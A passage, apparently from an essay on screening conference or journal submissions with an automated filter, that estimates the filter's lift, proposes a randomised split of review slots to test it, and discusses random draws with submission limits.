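
papers read × share of good submissions × (lift − 1).

In the earlier example of 3,000 submissions, where lift had fallen to 1.9, this comes to about five papers. At a lift of 1.2 it would be one, which is probably too few to justify the cost of running the filter and the time authors spend trying to pass it.

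If the lift is still uncertain after the audit, the operator can give half the expert review slots to the filter's choices and half to papers drawn at random from all submissions. Suppose each half has 1,000 papers, and 12 per cent of the filter's choices are good, compared with 9 per cent of the random ones. The difference of 3 percentage points is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 2.7 points, which is enough to show that the filter still helps. A venue with 170 slots would have to combine many rounds to reach the same precision.

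A random draw removes the reason to rewrite papers for the filter, but, like a lottery near the cut-off, it needs a limit on submissions per person. The operator can still reject papers with invented references before the draw. Experts then judge a random sample of the submissions that entered the draw, and their judgements are the best material for building and testing the next filter.
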